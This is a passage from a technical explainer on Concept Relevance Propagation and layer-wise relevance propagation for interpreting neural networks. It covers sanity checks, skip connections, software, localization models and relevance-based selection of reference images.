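They also tested a composite much like the one used for CRP, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, the random vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align in the convolutional layers. Because convolution is local, most of this alignment was local too. The upper layers could still determine which regions of the map were strong, but not which details stood out within a region. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 work on a grid of only 7 by 7, so a few 3 by 3 filters cover most of the image. In that network, the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole map.

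### What this would mean for conditional maps

*When Explanations Lie* appeared before CRP and says nothing about individual channels, but we can work out the consequence. Let R_{p,c} be the relevance of channel c at position p of its grid, and let m_{p,c} be the pattern of pixels that one unit of relevance at that position produces. The conditional map is

map of c = Σ_p R_{p,c} · m_{p,c}

If the convolutional layers below have converged locally, m_{p,c} is close to a pattern m_p that does not depend on the channel. The maps of two channels can then differ only because their grids of relevance differ. A channel for eyes and a channel for feathers would have clearly different maps if one responded on the head and the other on the wing. If both responded at the same position, their maps would show the same fine detail there, whatever each had detected.

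CRP would then lose much of its advantage over an enlarged grid. The channel would determine only the coarse distribution of brightness in a map, while the crisp outlines would come from the image and the lower layers. The effect should be strongest for high layers, which have the most z-plus steps below them. These layers also have the channels that are easiest to name.

Some published examples fit this prediction. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels in a late VGG-16 layer have maps centred on the animal's face, and Achtibat and colleagues could not say what each one contributed. But several channels may really have responded to the face, and the maps alone cannot show which explanation is right. A simple test is to give two channels the same grid of starting relevance and compare the resulting maps. If they look the same, the network's maps carry no detail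 specific to the channel. A second check is to recompute a few maps with the epsilon rule in every layer. These maps will be noisier, but they should not converge, because the epsilon rule is close to the basic one.

The objection applies less to the ranking of channels. Relevance reaches the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 only through the fully connected layers, where the composite uses the epsilon rule. In lower layers, the ranking also depends on z-plus steps in the layers above, so the objection applies there too.

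### Randomizing the weights

Sixt and colleagues also ran a test that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back toward the first, and compares each new map with the original. A map that stays the same cannot depend on the weights that changed. The usual measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

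Adebayo and colleagues had reported that guided backpropagation failed this test. Sixt and colleagues found that z-plus and most other modified rules also failed it on VGG-16, with similarities close to 1 even after they randomized some of the convolutional layers. They found the same split when they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The similarity was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Maps from the composite did change on VGG-16, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions, as the local convergence would suggest.

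Binder and colleagues, who include several developers of LRP, replied that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. They first showed that its ranking contradicts that of an occlusion test, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and recorded how fast the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the occlusion test, but ranked below them in the randomization test.

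Part of the explanation is that SSIM rewards noise. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so the similarity is almost zero and the method that produced them passes with an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy before and after randomization, which lowers their similarity whether or not they reflect the weights.

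Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to an area of lake or grass, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave that area blank both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five different sets of random weights, and the lake and grass stayed irrelevant in the maps each time.

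Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to remain influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues consider two groups with the same number of activations, where one group's activations are at least K times as large as the other's. They prove that the chance of the weaker group contributing more to a neuron is the probability that a standard Cauchy variable exceeds K, which is about 3% for K = 10.

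They conclude that the test is useful for checking whether the weights have any effect on a map, but not for choosing between methods that pass. They also acknowledge that occlusion is imperfect, because it creates unnatural images and its results depend on what replaces the hidden patch.

This reply weakens the randomization test much more than it weakens the rank-one objection. The cosine measurements use neither SSIM nor random weights, so neither criticism applies to them, and the reply does not affect the theorem. The two groups largely agree that the maps mainly follow strong activations in the lower layers. Binder and colleagues consider this proper behaviour for a heatmap, and they have a good case for a single heatmap. In CRP, however, the maps must also distinguish channels. The conditional maps of one image all share the same lower layers, so anything those layers determine is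 common to all the maps and cannot help tell the channels apart.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that modified backpropagation shows which input information the network used rather than scoring the inputs. If that is right, a conditional map is better evidence of where a channel's information came from than of how much each pixel contributed. The taxonomy in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists failed sanity checks as the typical failure of methods with modified propagation rules, and gives guided backpropagation as an example.

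### Which layer to examine

Achtibat and colleagues suggest starting with the higher layers, whose channels tend to be more abstract and specific to certain classes, and then following relevance down to simpler features. Channels in the lowest layers respond to edges and colours that many classes share. In their experience, channels are also easier to interpret in more accurate models, and easier in networks like VGG than in ResNets.

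High layers have drawbacks too. Their grids are coarse, and more z-plus steps separate them from the pixels. If two channels in a high layer have similar pixel maps, comparing the lower-layer channels that feed them may still reveal a difference.

Networks with skip connections need an extra check. In a residual network (ResNet), each block computes a correction g(h) and adds it to its own input h:

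h′ = h + g(h)

Relevance that reaches the sum can flow back through the correction g(h) or through the skip connection that carries h. If h contributes 9 to a neuron and g(h) contributes 1, the basic rule sends 90% of the relevance along the skip connection and the remaining 10% through the convolutional layers inside the block. The conditional maps for all channels of such a layer therefore add up to only that 10% of the heatmap.

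The shares can be very uneven. In the ResNet34 that Achtibat and colleagues examined, one convolutional layer received about 52% of the total relevance on average, while most received less than 7% and the weakest about 0.6%. A channel with a fifth of the relevance in the weakest layer accounts for only about 0.12% of the score. Setting all of that layer's channels to zero left the model with more than 80% of its confidence on average. It therefore makes sense to compute each layer's share before interpreting its channels. Alternatively, one can place the mask on the output of a whole block, after the addition that rejoins all paths.

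Skip connections also affect the randomization test. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the class scores and the maps hardly changed. They used LRP to separate the part of the map that came through the skip connection from the part that came through the randomized layer, and only the second, weaker part changed.

A layer's share also depends on how the program splits relevance at the addition. The project page *lrp for resnet* describes two options, both of which conserve the total relevance. Symmetric splitting sends half along each route, while ratio-based splitting divides it according to the sizes of the two outputs. In the example with contributions of 9 and 1, symmetric splitting would raise the block's share from 10% to 50%. Figures such as 52% and 0.6% therefore depend on the rules as well as the network, and are comparable only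 between analyses that use the same rules.

### Software and running times

Achtibat and colleagues published their code as zennit-crp, an extension of the LRP library Zennit. Zennit's *Getting started* explains that the library works only on models built entirely from modules, PyTorch's standard building blocks, because it overwrites the modules' gradients. Activation functions must therefore be modules too.

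This restriction matters for parallel paths. Programmers often write the addition in a ResNet block as a plain plus sign, which is not a module, so no rule can attach to it. The gradient of a sum passes in full to both terms, so if relevance simply replaced the gradient, 10 units arriving at the addition would become 10 on each route, and the total would double. Achtibat and colleagues therefore mention the handling of skip connections, along with batch normalization, as a main target of canonization. According to the package page, *zennit crp*, the documentation is still under development and the interfaces may change, so users should test the result. They can do this by adding up the relevance just above and just below a block. The totals should match, apart from small losses to epsilon and biases.

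Computing the maps is fast. Achtibat and colleagues timed version 0.6.0 on two graphics cards, using a VGG-16 with batch normalization and the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set:

| step | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Titan RTX |
|---|---|---|
| find reference images for all 13 convolutional layers | 27 min | 21 min |
| compute masks that highlight the relevant parts of the reference images | 50 min | 28 min |
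| rank the channels for one image and compute maps for the top few | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| compute maps for all 512 channels of one layer | 11.6 s | 8 s |

A single conditional map therefore takes about 16 to 23 milliseconds when computed in bulk. The first two steps run only once per model, and several graphics cards can share the work. But the reference images depend on relevance scores, so changing the propagation rules means repeating both steps.

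### Attention layers

The rules described so far assume that a neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights. This assumption fails for attention layers, the central component of transformers, because they compute weighted averages of vectors from different positions in the input, with weights that depend on the input. A propagation rule for attention must therefore specify how to divide relevance between the weights and the vectors they multiply, and how to pass it through the softmax function that produces the weights. Transformers also normalize with a mean and spread computed for each input, so canonization cannot merge this step into fixed weights.

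AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers. Le and Li (2026) use it in *CRANE* to look for neurons specific to one language in the language model LLaMA2-7B. They sum each neuron's relevance over all the words or word fragments of a text, much as CRP sums a channel's relevance over all positions in an image. They then select neurons whose relevance is unusually concentrated in a few texts of one language and set those neurons' outputs to zero.

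Removing the neurons selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 22.3%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 36.0%. Removing these neurons also lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8% to 35.2%, which means many of them were not specific to Vietnamese. Removing the neurons selected for Chinese lowered accuracy on a Chinese test from 34.7% to 33.1%, while removing random neurons lowered it further, to 31.7%.

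## Reading the maps for a single image

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so every prediction comes with 512 conditional maps for that layer alone. Nobody reads all of them. Achtibat and colleagues work through a prediction in order of relevance instead:

1. Choose a class and a layer, and propagate the class score down to that layer.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions and rank the channels by the result.
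3. Compute class-seeded maps for the top few channels, usually five.
4. Set each map beside the channel's reference images, which come from a dataset and show what the network mostly uses the channel for.
5. Note where each map is strong, whether the channel's relevance is positive or negative, and what share of the layer's total it makes up.

One of the paper's worked examples is a photograph of a cat and a dog, which a VGG-16 with batch normalization classifies as "tabby cat". Channel 281 ranks first in the last convolutional layer, with 5.8% of the relevance. Its map covers the cat's head and body, and its reference images show cats. The paper concludes that the network uses this channel to detect the head and the fur pattern, then examines channel 125, which ranks second.

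Reference images usually share several features, and the map narrows down which of these shared features is present at the place that mattered. The label is still a person's judgement, and Achtibat and colleagues call their own labels subjective.

A channel's share of the relevance shows how much it contributes to the decision. Channel 281 ranks first, but most of the relevance is spread across the other 511 channels. In another example, a network correctly identifies a type of premature heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. One of its channels detects a high peak followed by a valley, a shape typical of such beats. The match is reassuring, but the channel holds only 4.4% of the relevance, so it accounts for a small part of the decision.

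That figure is a share of the total *absolute* relevance, which is a safer denominator than the class score when some channels count against the class. For the second class of the small network, the hidden relevances are −3 and 4, and the score is 1. The relevances are −300% and 400% of the score, but −43% and 57% of the absolute total, 7.

### The northern flicker

The ordinary heatmap for the northern flicker marked the bird's black eye and the red stripe on its head. The classifier is a ResNet34 trained on photographs of birds. Achtibat and colleagues examined the layer that held about half of the total relevance in their measurements on this architecture. Its five most relevant channels are:

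| channel | label | where the map is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | dots | torso |
| 10 | red spot | head |
| 187 | black eyes | head |
| 19 | elongated dots and stripes | wings |

The most relevant feature is the dotted texture of the plumage, which would be hard to guess from the heatmap. The reference images also help determine whether colour or shape matters, which the heatmap leaves unclear. With everything outside the relevant area blacked out, the images for channel 10 are all red, and those for channel 187 contain only black or brown eyes.

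This is good evidence that colour matters, but it doesn't rule out that shape matters too, since the reference images for channel 10 show red *spots*. Reference images can separate two properties only if one varies while the other stays the same. Recolouring the stripe in the photograph and recomputing the score would be a more direct test.

### Brightness and total contribution

The flicker's dots, like the dog's fur in the earlier example, contribute more than small features that stand out in the heatmap because they cover more pixels. A channel's contribution is its average relevance per pixel multiplied by the number of pixels, while brightness in the heatmap depends only on the relevance per pixel.

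Suppose a fur channel contributes 30 points to the class score, spread evenly over 15,000 pixels, and an eye channel contributes 10 points, spread evenly over 200 pixels. Each fur pixel receives 0.002 and each eye pixel 0.05. On a common colour scale, the eye is 25 times as bright as the fur, although its channel contributes a third as much to the score.

Programs often scale each map by its own maximum, so that the strongest pixel is always fully red. This makes faint maps visible but removes the difference in strength between maps. The fur and eye maps are now equally bright. A third channel that contributes only 0.3 points over the same 15,000 pixels as the fur channel gets an identical map, even though the fur channel contributes a hundred times as much. Separately scaled maps are useful for comparing positions, but comparing strengths requires either the totals printed beside the maps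 or a common scale.

### Ranking channels within a region

A channel that matters little overall may matter a great deal in one part of the image. To find such channels, Achtibat and colleagues choose a region I and sum each channel's map inside it:

R_I(x | θ) = Σ R_i(x | θ), where the sum runs over all pixels i in I

In the small network, the relevance map through h₁ is (4, 2, 0) and the map through h₂ is (0, 1, 3). Summed over the whole image, h₁ has more relevance than h₂ (6 against 4), but on the third pixel alone, h₂ has more (3 against 0).

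One example is a photograph of a white stork. In a region around the beak, the three most relevant channels respond to colours and are labelled "red spot", "red-orange" and "red". In a region on the right wing, the top three respond to textures and are labelled "parallel lines", "finely lined" and "wooly".

Regional ranking is most useful where the heatmap shows relevance that the top channels for the whole image don't explain. In the photograph of the tabby cat, the heatmap shows a little relevance on some flowers at the bottom, but the top channels for the whole image relate to cats. In the flower region, the top channels are 438, whose reference images show flowerpots, and 495, whose reference images show pastures, with 6.1% and 5.4% of the region's relevance. The network therefore draws a small part of its evidence for "tabby cat" from plants.

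Regional shares become unreliable where contributions cancel. At the middle pixel, for example, the contributions for the second class of the small network sum to 0, so a share of that total is meaningless.

### The concept atlas

A concept atlas applies the regional ranking to every part of the image. A segmentation program divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Each patch is shown in the colour of the channel with the most relevance in it, and dots in another colour mark the second most relevant channel.

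In the flicker's atlas, "red spot" and "black eyes" rank highest at the head, while the two channels for dots cover most of the upper body. The atlas also shows more clearly than the separate maps that "red spot" ranks second in the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe.

Patches with hardly any relevance also have a leading channel, and colouring them in would clutter the picture. Achtibat and colleagues leave out patches whose average relevance per pixel is below a tenth of the highest patch average. They use the average because a threshold on individual relevance values would tend to hide features that are important but spread out, like fur. An atlas can also assign a channel to each pixel, which resolves smaller features but becomes noisy when many channels are involved or their maps are grainy.

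The atlas ranks the channels it includes by their relevance to each patch, but the colour doesn't show whether the top channel leads by a little or a lot. The published atlases also include only a few channels, five for the flicker and nine in a more detailed version, so the most relevant channel for a patch may be missing.

In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, VGG-16 classifies an image of a man standing in water as "swimming trunks". Three of the five most relevant channels respond to his upper body, skin and hair, and the other two respond to the water. None responds to the trunks. Achtibat and colleagues take this as a sign that the network gets the right answer from the wrong features. The top five channels show that skin and water matter, but they don't rule out that the trunks matter too, because a channel for trunks might rank tenth. The natural next step would be to rank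 the channels within the area of the trunks.

In a photograph of a hedge maze, too, the top five channels explain only part of the ordinary heatmap. Four follow the paths and one responds to green grass texture, but the heatmap also marks the background trees and the lower corners. Achtibat and colleagues suggest examining further channels for those areas.

### Splitting a channel into lower-layer channels

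When a channel's label is vague or combines several things, the layers below can show what it is made of. We keep only the relevance of the chosen channel c, propagate it down one layer and sum it separately for each channel i there:

R_i(x | θ_c) = Σ R_(u,v,i)(x | θ_c), where the sum runs over all positions (u, v)

Channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has the label "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, Achtibat and colleagues draw a graph of the two channels that contribute most at each step through the two convolutional layers below. Some of these channels describe the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby"), and others describe the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). So the channel combines an animal with its perch, and part of the evidence for "bee-eater" comes from the branch.

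An accurate graph takes several backward passes. Suppose that channel 102 holds 10 points of relevance, of which a feather channel in the layer below receives 6 and a wood channel 4. If the same pass continues for another layer, it might give 5 points to a channel for threads and 5 to a channel for knobs. These totals don't determine the connections:

| | through feathers | through wood | total |
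|---|---|---|---|
| *one possibility* | | | |
| threads | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| knobs | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| *another possibility* | | | |
| threads | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| knobs | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The layer below adds up the relevance arriving from feathers and from wood, just as a heatmap adds up the channels. To separate them, we need one pass that keeps only channel 102 and feathers, and another that keeps only channel 102 and wood. A graph with two contributors at each of two steps therefore takes three passes, one for channel 102 and one for each of its contributors. Each further layer needs a pass for every channel we want to split.

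The extra passes also produce a pixel map for each route. Channel 469 in the last layer of the other VGG-16 responds to "lizard legs and heads" in a photograph of a green anole. The maps for some routes mark the head, and the maps for others mark the legs.

Such a graph applies to only one image. In another photograph, channel 102 might respond to fur on a branch through different lower channels. The graph's arrows also show only support, because the z-plus rule leaves out any lower channel that partly suppressed "animal on branch".

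Even so, a graph can change how we interpret a prediction. In a photograph of a leopard, a channel labelled "animal in dry grassland" is relevant to the class, and its map covers both the animal and the vegetation. The graph shows that the channel's main contributors respond to leaves, grass and straw, while channels for spots contribute less. Much of the evidence that seems to come from the leopard therefore comes from its surroundings.

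### What the sign means

Four channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 with batch normalization illustrate sign most clearly. Achtibat and colleagues found them by grouping channels that respond to the same places in the same images. All four detect buttons or keys. The reference images show round buttons and dials for channels 7 and 94, rectangular computer keys for channel 357, and a mixture for channel 446. Someone who looked only at activations might merge the four into one "button" concept.

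For one photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop, the four activation maps are much alike within each image. The relevance is not:

| channel | reference images | relevance for "remote control" | relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard keys | negative | positive |
| 446 | round and angular keys | about zero | about zero or slightly negative |

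The network therefore seems to distinguish the two classes by small differences between these channels. Channel 446 is highly relevant for the class "typewriter keyboard", so it is not redundant either.

The sign of a channel's relevance depends on the image and the class, so channel 357 is not positive or negative in itself. Its negative relevance for "remote control" means that the channel responded and its response lowered the score. If its pattern had been missing, its relevance would have been zero.

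Channels with negative relevance are easy to overlook because ranking by signed relevance puts them at the end of the list. For a network that classifies faces as male or female, Achtibat and colleagues rank by absolute value instead. In one photograph, which the network correctly classifies as female, the heatmap has a negative area on a yellow collar. The heatmap alone doesn't show whether the network is responding to the colour or to the collar itself. The map and reference images of channels 126 and 56 show that it responds to shirt collars and counts them against "female".

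The network classifies another photograph, of one of the male authors in a blond wig, as female. Three of the five most relevant channels respond to beards and have negative relevance. Channels for long hair and for eyes and eyebrows that the network associates with women have positive relevance, which, together with that of lower-ranked channels, outweighs the negative relevance. A list of only the channels with positive relevance would have suggested that the network had not detected the beard.

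### Segmentation and object detection

Ordinary heatmaps are even less informative for networks that locate objects. When a segmentation network marks the pixels of a bus, the heatmap for "bus" covers the bus and looks much like the output. Dreyer and colleagues extend CRP to such networks with L-CRP (CRP for localization models), which changes only the starting relevance.

To explain box k of an object detector as an instance of class y, L-CRP gives box b and class c the starting relevance

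R_(b,c) = f_(b,c)(x) if b = k and c = y, and 0 otherwise

For a segmentation network, it starts from the scores for class y at all pixels (p, q) where y is the highest-scoring class:

R_(p,q,c) = f_(p,q,c)(x) if c = y and y wins at (p, q), and 0 otherwise

Pixels with high scores therefore count for more than in the preprint by Dreyer and colleagues, which gave each of these pixels a starting relevance of 1. With either method, the user can assign starting relevance to only part of the object, such as the wheels of the bus.

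For the whole bus, the two most relevant channels respond to wheels and to the yellow and black of American school buses. For a horse jumping a hurdle, one relevant channel responds to vertical bars, and its map highlights the hurdle, so the network partly uses the hurdle to recognize the horse.

Because these datasets include the outline or box of each object, Dreyer and colleagues can measure such reliance on the background. A channel's context score is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object, averaged over n images:

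C = (1/n) Σ (positive relevance outside the object / all positive relevance)

The score depends on the class as well as the channel. One channel in the detector YOLOv6 responds to a wavy texture in the blankets on beds, in the feathers of birds, which are part of the object, and in the water around boats, which is background.

To check the scores, they replaced the backgrounds of 60 detections with noise or plain colours, either fully or at half strength. They then measured how much each channel's relevance changed, relative to the larger of its values before and after. A channel with a high context score should change a lot. They repeated this for three layers in each of four networks and compared several kinds of map as the basis for the context score:

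| basis of the context score | typical deviation from the measured change, in percentage points | correlation |
|---|---|---|
| L-CRP pixel maps | 16 to 20 | 0.69 |
| relevance in the channel's own grid | 17 to 22 | 0.67 |
| activation in the channel's own grid | 36 to 48 | 0.65 |

Activations greatly overestimate the context because they don't distinguish between objects. When an image contains several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin is active on all of them, so its activation on the others is counted as background for the giraffe being explained. Relevance maps avoid this problem, and computing them down to the pixels is only slightly better than using the coarse grid.

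However, this check depends on LRP because it measures changes in a channel's relevance rather than in the network's output. Experiments that alter the network or the image provide stronger evidence.

In one example, YOLOv6 detects a frisbee in a photograph with a dog, and several of the channels relevant to the detection respond to the dog. When Dreyer and colleagues remove the dog and fill in the gap, the model no longer detects the frisbee. Across many images, setting the dog channels to zero lowers the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog is present and makes no significant difference otherwise. The effect of the dog is therefore small on average, and this photograph is an extreme case.

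Surfboards and people show a similar dependence, but removing channels for people affects the detection of surfboards more than removing channels for surfboards affects the detection of people. This fits the training data, in which 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. In four photographs in the preprint by Dreyer and colleagues, setting three of a layer's 512 channels to zero makes the detector miss the surfboard.

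They also tested how well different rankings identify the channels a detection depends on, by setting the top-ranked channels to zero one after another. Ranking by activation did worst, producing the smallest drop in output in all four networks. The epsilon rule did best in three of them, and Grad-CAM, which weights activations by gradients, did best in the fourth. The z-plus rule, which they used for the context scores, did worse than epsilon in all four, but its scores varied less between images of the same class. They recommend the gamma rule as a compromise.

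### Explanations that stay hard to read

The flicker and button examples are easy to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues also publish three that are not, and they suggest four reasons for such failures. Several channels may detect nearly the same thing. A channel may represent something abstract, ill-defined or mixed. The reference images may be poor, for instance because they are all alike. Or the map may not single out one part of the image.

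The main difficulty in interpreting VGG-16's classification of a lamp shade is that the maps are unclear. Three of the five leading channels might respond to the shade's brushy texture, its lower edge, or both, and their maps cover both features. Achtibat and colleagues suggest splitting these channels into lower-layer channels to find out how the network uses them.

For the koala, the greater problem is that the four face-centred channels are similar. Three of them could each stand for the fur, the eye or both. The fifth channel seems to respond to a tapered shape, but nothing in the photograph obviously matches it. The label may be wrong, or the channel may detect something people have no word for.

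For a gray catbird, two of the five leading channels clearly respond to the colour gray. The reference images for another show gray birds, many with long, straight beaks, so the channel might detect the colour or straight lines. It is unclear whether the other two respond to particular types of head. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the dataset, which contains only birds, so every reference image shows a beak, feathers and a head, whatever the channel detects. Their remedy is to draw the reference images from a more varied collection.

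## Finding the images for which a neuron matters most

Channel 10 of the bird classifier has the label "red spot" because its reference images all show something red. A program picked those few images out of thousands, and a different criterion might have led to a different label. The usual criterion, activation maximization (ActMax), picks the images on which a channel is most active. As a complement, Achtibat and colleagues propose relevance maximization (RelMax), which picks the images on which the channel contributes most to a class score.

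### Ranking by activation and by relevance

A channel has an activation zᵢ(x) at each position i of its grid, so a ranking must first reduce the grid to one number per image. ActMax takes either the sum or the largest value:

A_sum(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x)  and  A_max(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ(x)

It then sorts the dataset by this number and keeps the first k images, often eight in the CRP paper.

Some versions of ActMax generate an image instead, by repeatedly changing its pixels in the direction that raises the activation. Achtibat and colleagues prefer existing photographs, because generated images rarely look natural and earlier user studies found that people understand real examples more easily.

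RelMax replaces the activation with the relevance Rᵢ(x | θ), where θ contains the class to explain:

R_sum(x | θ) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)  and  R_max(x | θ) = maxᵢ Rᵢ(x | θ)

The procedure is:

1. Run an image through the network and choose a class for it, normally its true class.
2. Propagate the score of that class backwards with LRP.
3. In every layer, reduce each channel's relevance to its sum or its maximum, and store the result.
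4. Repeat this for every image in the dataset.
5. For each channel, sort the stored values and keep the k highest-ranked images.

Step 2 needs no channel mask, so one pass per image is enough for all channels of all layers, which is why the search is so fast.

*What is Missing?* (2026) describes feature visualization, the family of methods that includes ActMax, as reducing a network to a single causal path from the input to the chosen neuron. What happens between that neuron and the output does not affect the result. RelMax also takes into account the path from the neuron to the output.

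### An active neuron that contributes nothing

Let x₁ and x₂ be the activations of two neurons, and let the output be ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Two images give these values:

| image | x₁ | x₂ | output | relevance of x₁ | relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Image B produces the same contributions, 3 and −1, as the example used to illustrate the basic rule, so x₁ again receives a relevance of 3. For image A, the ReLU returns 0, so there is no relevance to pass back. ActMax picks A to represent x₁ because the activation of x₁ is 5 for A and only 3 for B, whereas RelMax picks B. Achtibat and colleagues use a unit of this kind to show how images with high activations can have no relevance.

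Removing the neuron by setting x₁ to zero leaves the output for A at 0 but lowers the output for B from 2 to 0, which supports RelMax in this example.

RelMax works less well for x₂. This neuron only ever lowers the output, so its highest relevance is the 0 in image A, and RelMax would represent it by an image in which it has no relevance. Sorting from the most negative value instead selects B. But setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 0 to 5 for A and only from 2 to 3 for B, so the neuron suppressed the output far more in A. LRP assigns it no relevance there because x₂ reduced the output all the way to 0. RelMax is therefore better suited to finding what a neuron supports than what it suppresses.

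### When the two rankings agree

For a neuron h in the last hidden layer, directly below a linear output, ActMax and RelMax can give the same ranking. The score f of a fixed class is a weighted sum of the activations in this layer, possibly plus a bias. If relevance starts at f, the epsilon rule with a negligible ε gives

R_h = (w_h a_h / f) · f = w_h a_h

The score cancels, leaving the neuron's activation multiplied by the weight w_h, which is the same for every image. If w_h is positive, sorting by relevance therefore gives the same order as sorting by activation. If it is negative, RelMax reverses the order. A similar argument applies to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, which averages each channel over all positions before the linear output, provided that we rank by the sum over positions.

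In lower layers, the factor that multiplies the activation depends on the image, because it depends on which neurons in the layers above are active. In an intermediate layer of a ResNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.111 between average activation and average relevance for the neurons of one channel. For one strongly activating neuron, the correlation between activation and relevance across images was 0.547. The second figure is more informative about reference images, because both methods of choosing them compare different images for the same neuron or channel, whereas the first figure compares positions within a channel. Each figure comes from a single example, so we can't infer from either what is typical of a network.

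### Which class to explain

The rankings can also separate in the last hidden layer if the class changes from image to image. Take a neuron that responds to stripes, with a weight of 2 for the class "zebra", 1 for "tiger" and −1 for "horse":

| image | activation | relevance for the true class | relevance for "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| tiger | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| horse behind a striped fence | 5 | −5 | 10 |

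If we explain each image for its true class, the zebra comes first and the horse last. This ranking shows where stripes helped the network towards the correct answer, but it requires labels. Using the predicted class instead requires no labels. If the network mistakes the horse for a zebra, the relevance for that image becomes 10 and the horse comes first.

The third option is to explain the same class for every image, whatever the image shows. For "zebra", the ranking is then the same as for activation, as expected from the derivation, and the fence comes first. This can still be useful for finding errors, because it shows that the neuron's response to a fence would contribute to the network's score for "zebra".

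Achtibat and colleagues use class-conditional selection to make mixed sets of reference images easier to interpret. They average a channel's relevance for each class to find the classes for which it matters most, then select images separately for each of those classes. For channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the top classes are "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The images show red berries, red stripes on vehicles and the red skin on hens' heads, so the common feature is the colour. For channel 209, the classes are "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail", which all have a regular texture of dots. In both cases, the shared feature is easy to see because the objects otherwise have little in common.

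ActMax can imitate this by searching only among images with a given label. However, a photograph labelled "frisbee" may also contain a dog, and a channel that responds to the dog would then seem to represent frisbees. Its relevance for "frisbee" would be small, or negative if the channel counts against that class.

### Sum or maximum

Ranking images by the sum favours patterns that cover much of the image, while ranking by the maximum favours strong responses in one place. Suppose a channel has an activation of 0.5 at 100 positions in one image and an activation of 10 at two positions in another. The first image ranks higher by the sum (50 against 20) and the second by the maximum (10 against 0.5).

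With ActMax, neither the sum nor the maximum works for every channel. Channel 323 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 seems to respond to water, which usually fills a large area. ActMax finds maritime scenes for this channel when it uses the sum, but mostly the legs of long-haired dogs when it uses the maximum. For channel 126 in the layer below, the maximum finds bow ties and neckties, while the sum finds round shapes and the colour orange. RelMax finds maritime scenes for the first channel and ties for the second with either the sum or the maximum.

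To see how general this is, Achtibat and colleagues measured how much the sets of the top 8 and top 32 images changed when they switched from the sum to the maximum, using the channels in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The RelMax sets changed less than the ActMax sets. They attribute this to RelMax considering only images in which the channel helped with the classification, which leaves a smaller pool of candidates and so fewer odd cases that can reach the top.

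Stability doesn't mean that the images are right, though. A method that ignored the channel and always returned the eight images that the network classifies most confidently would be perfectly stable, but readers would learn nothing about any channel from those images. RelMax has a mild form of this problem, because its scores grow with the network's confidence. Checking how often unrelated channels share reference images would be a useful control.

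In the examples of water and ties, Achtibat and colleagues judge which images are misleading partly by the classes for which each channel has the most relevance. For channel 323, these classes include "scuba diver" and "tiger shark". This criterion favours RelMax because RelMax chooses its images using the same relevance scores.

### Normalization and the choice of dataset

If the backward pass starts at the class score, a channel's relevance also depends on the network's confidence, because an image with a higher score has more relevance to distribute. Suppose a channel receives 10% of a score of 20 in one image and 30% of a score of 5 in another. Its relevance is 2 in the first image and 1.5 in the second, so RelMax ranks the first higher, although the channel contributed a larger share of the class score in the second.

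Dividing by the total absolute relevance in the layer removes this effect:

R_norm(x | θ) = R(x | θ) / Σₖ |Rₖ(x | θ)|

The shares of 10% and 30% now decide the order (if all relevance in the layer is positive), and the second image comes first.

Achtibat and colleagues generally recommend the unnormalized version, which tends to exclude images that the network does not recognize. Normalization can rank an image highly even when its class score is negligible, as long as the channel accounts for much of the little relevance there is. Combining normalization with a freely chosen class is therefore risky, because most images in the dataset will not show that class.

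Normalization is more useful when the reference images come from outside the training data. Achtibat and colleagues expanded the search to include photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, to make the bird classifier's reference images more varied. The labels for two of the channels used to recognize the northern flicker became much easier to justify, because the images for channel 130 now shared only a texture of dots about three pixels wide, and those for channel 10 shared only a red spot.

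Few ImageNet photographs ranked near the top without normalization, because a bird classifier gives low scores to drills and teapots, but more appeared with it. These photographs help a person separate the dots from the bird. However, the classifier was never trained to handle such images, so they are better evidence of what the channel detects than of how the network normally uses it.

### Cropping and masking the images

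Even a well-chosen photograph contains more than the feature that matters to the neuron. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose most activating images all contain both a cat and a basketball. We can't tell from these images alone whether the neuron responds to the cat, the ball or the combination.

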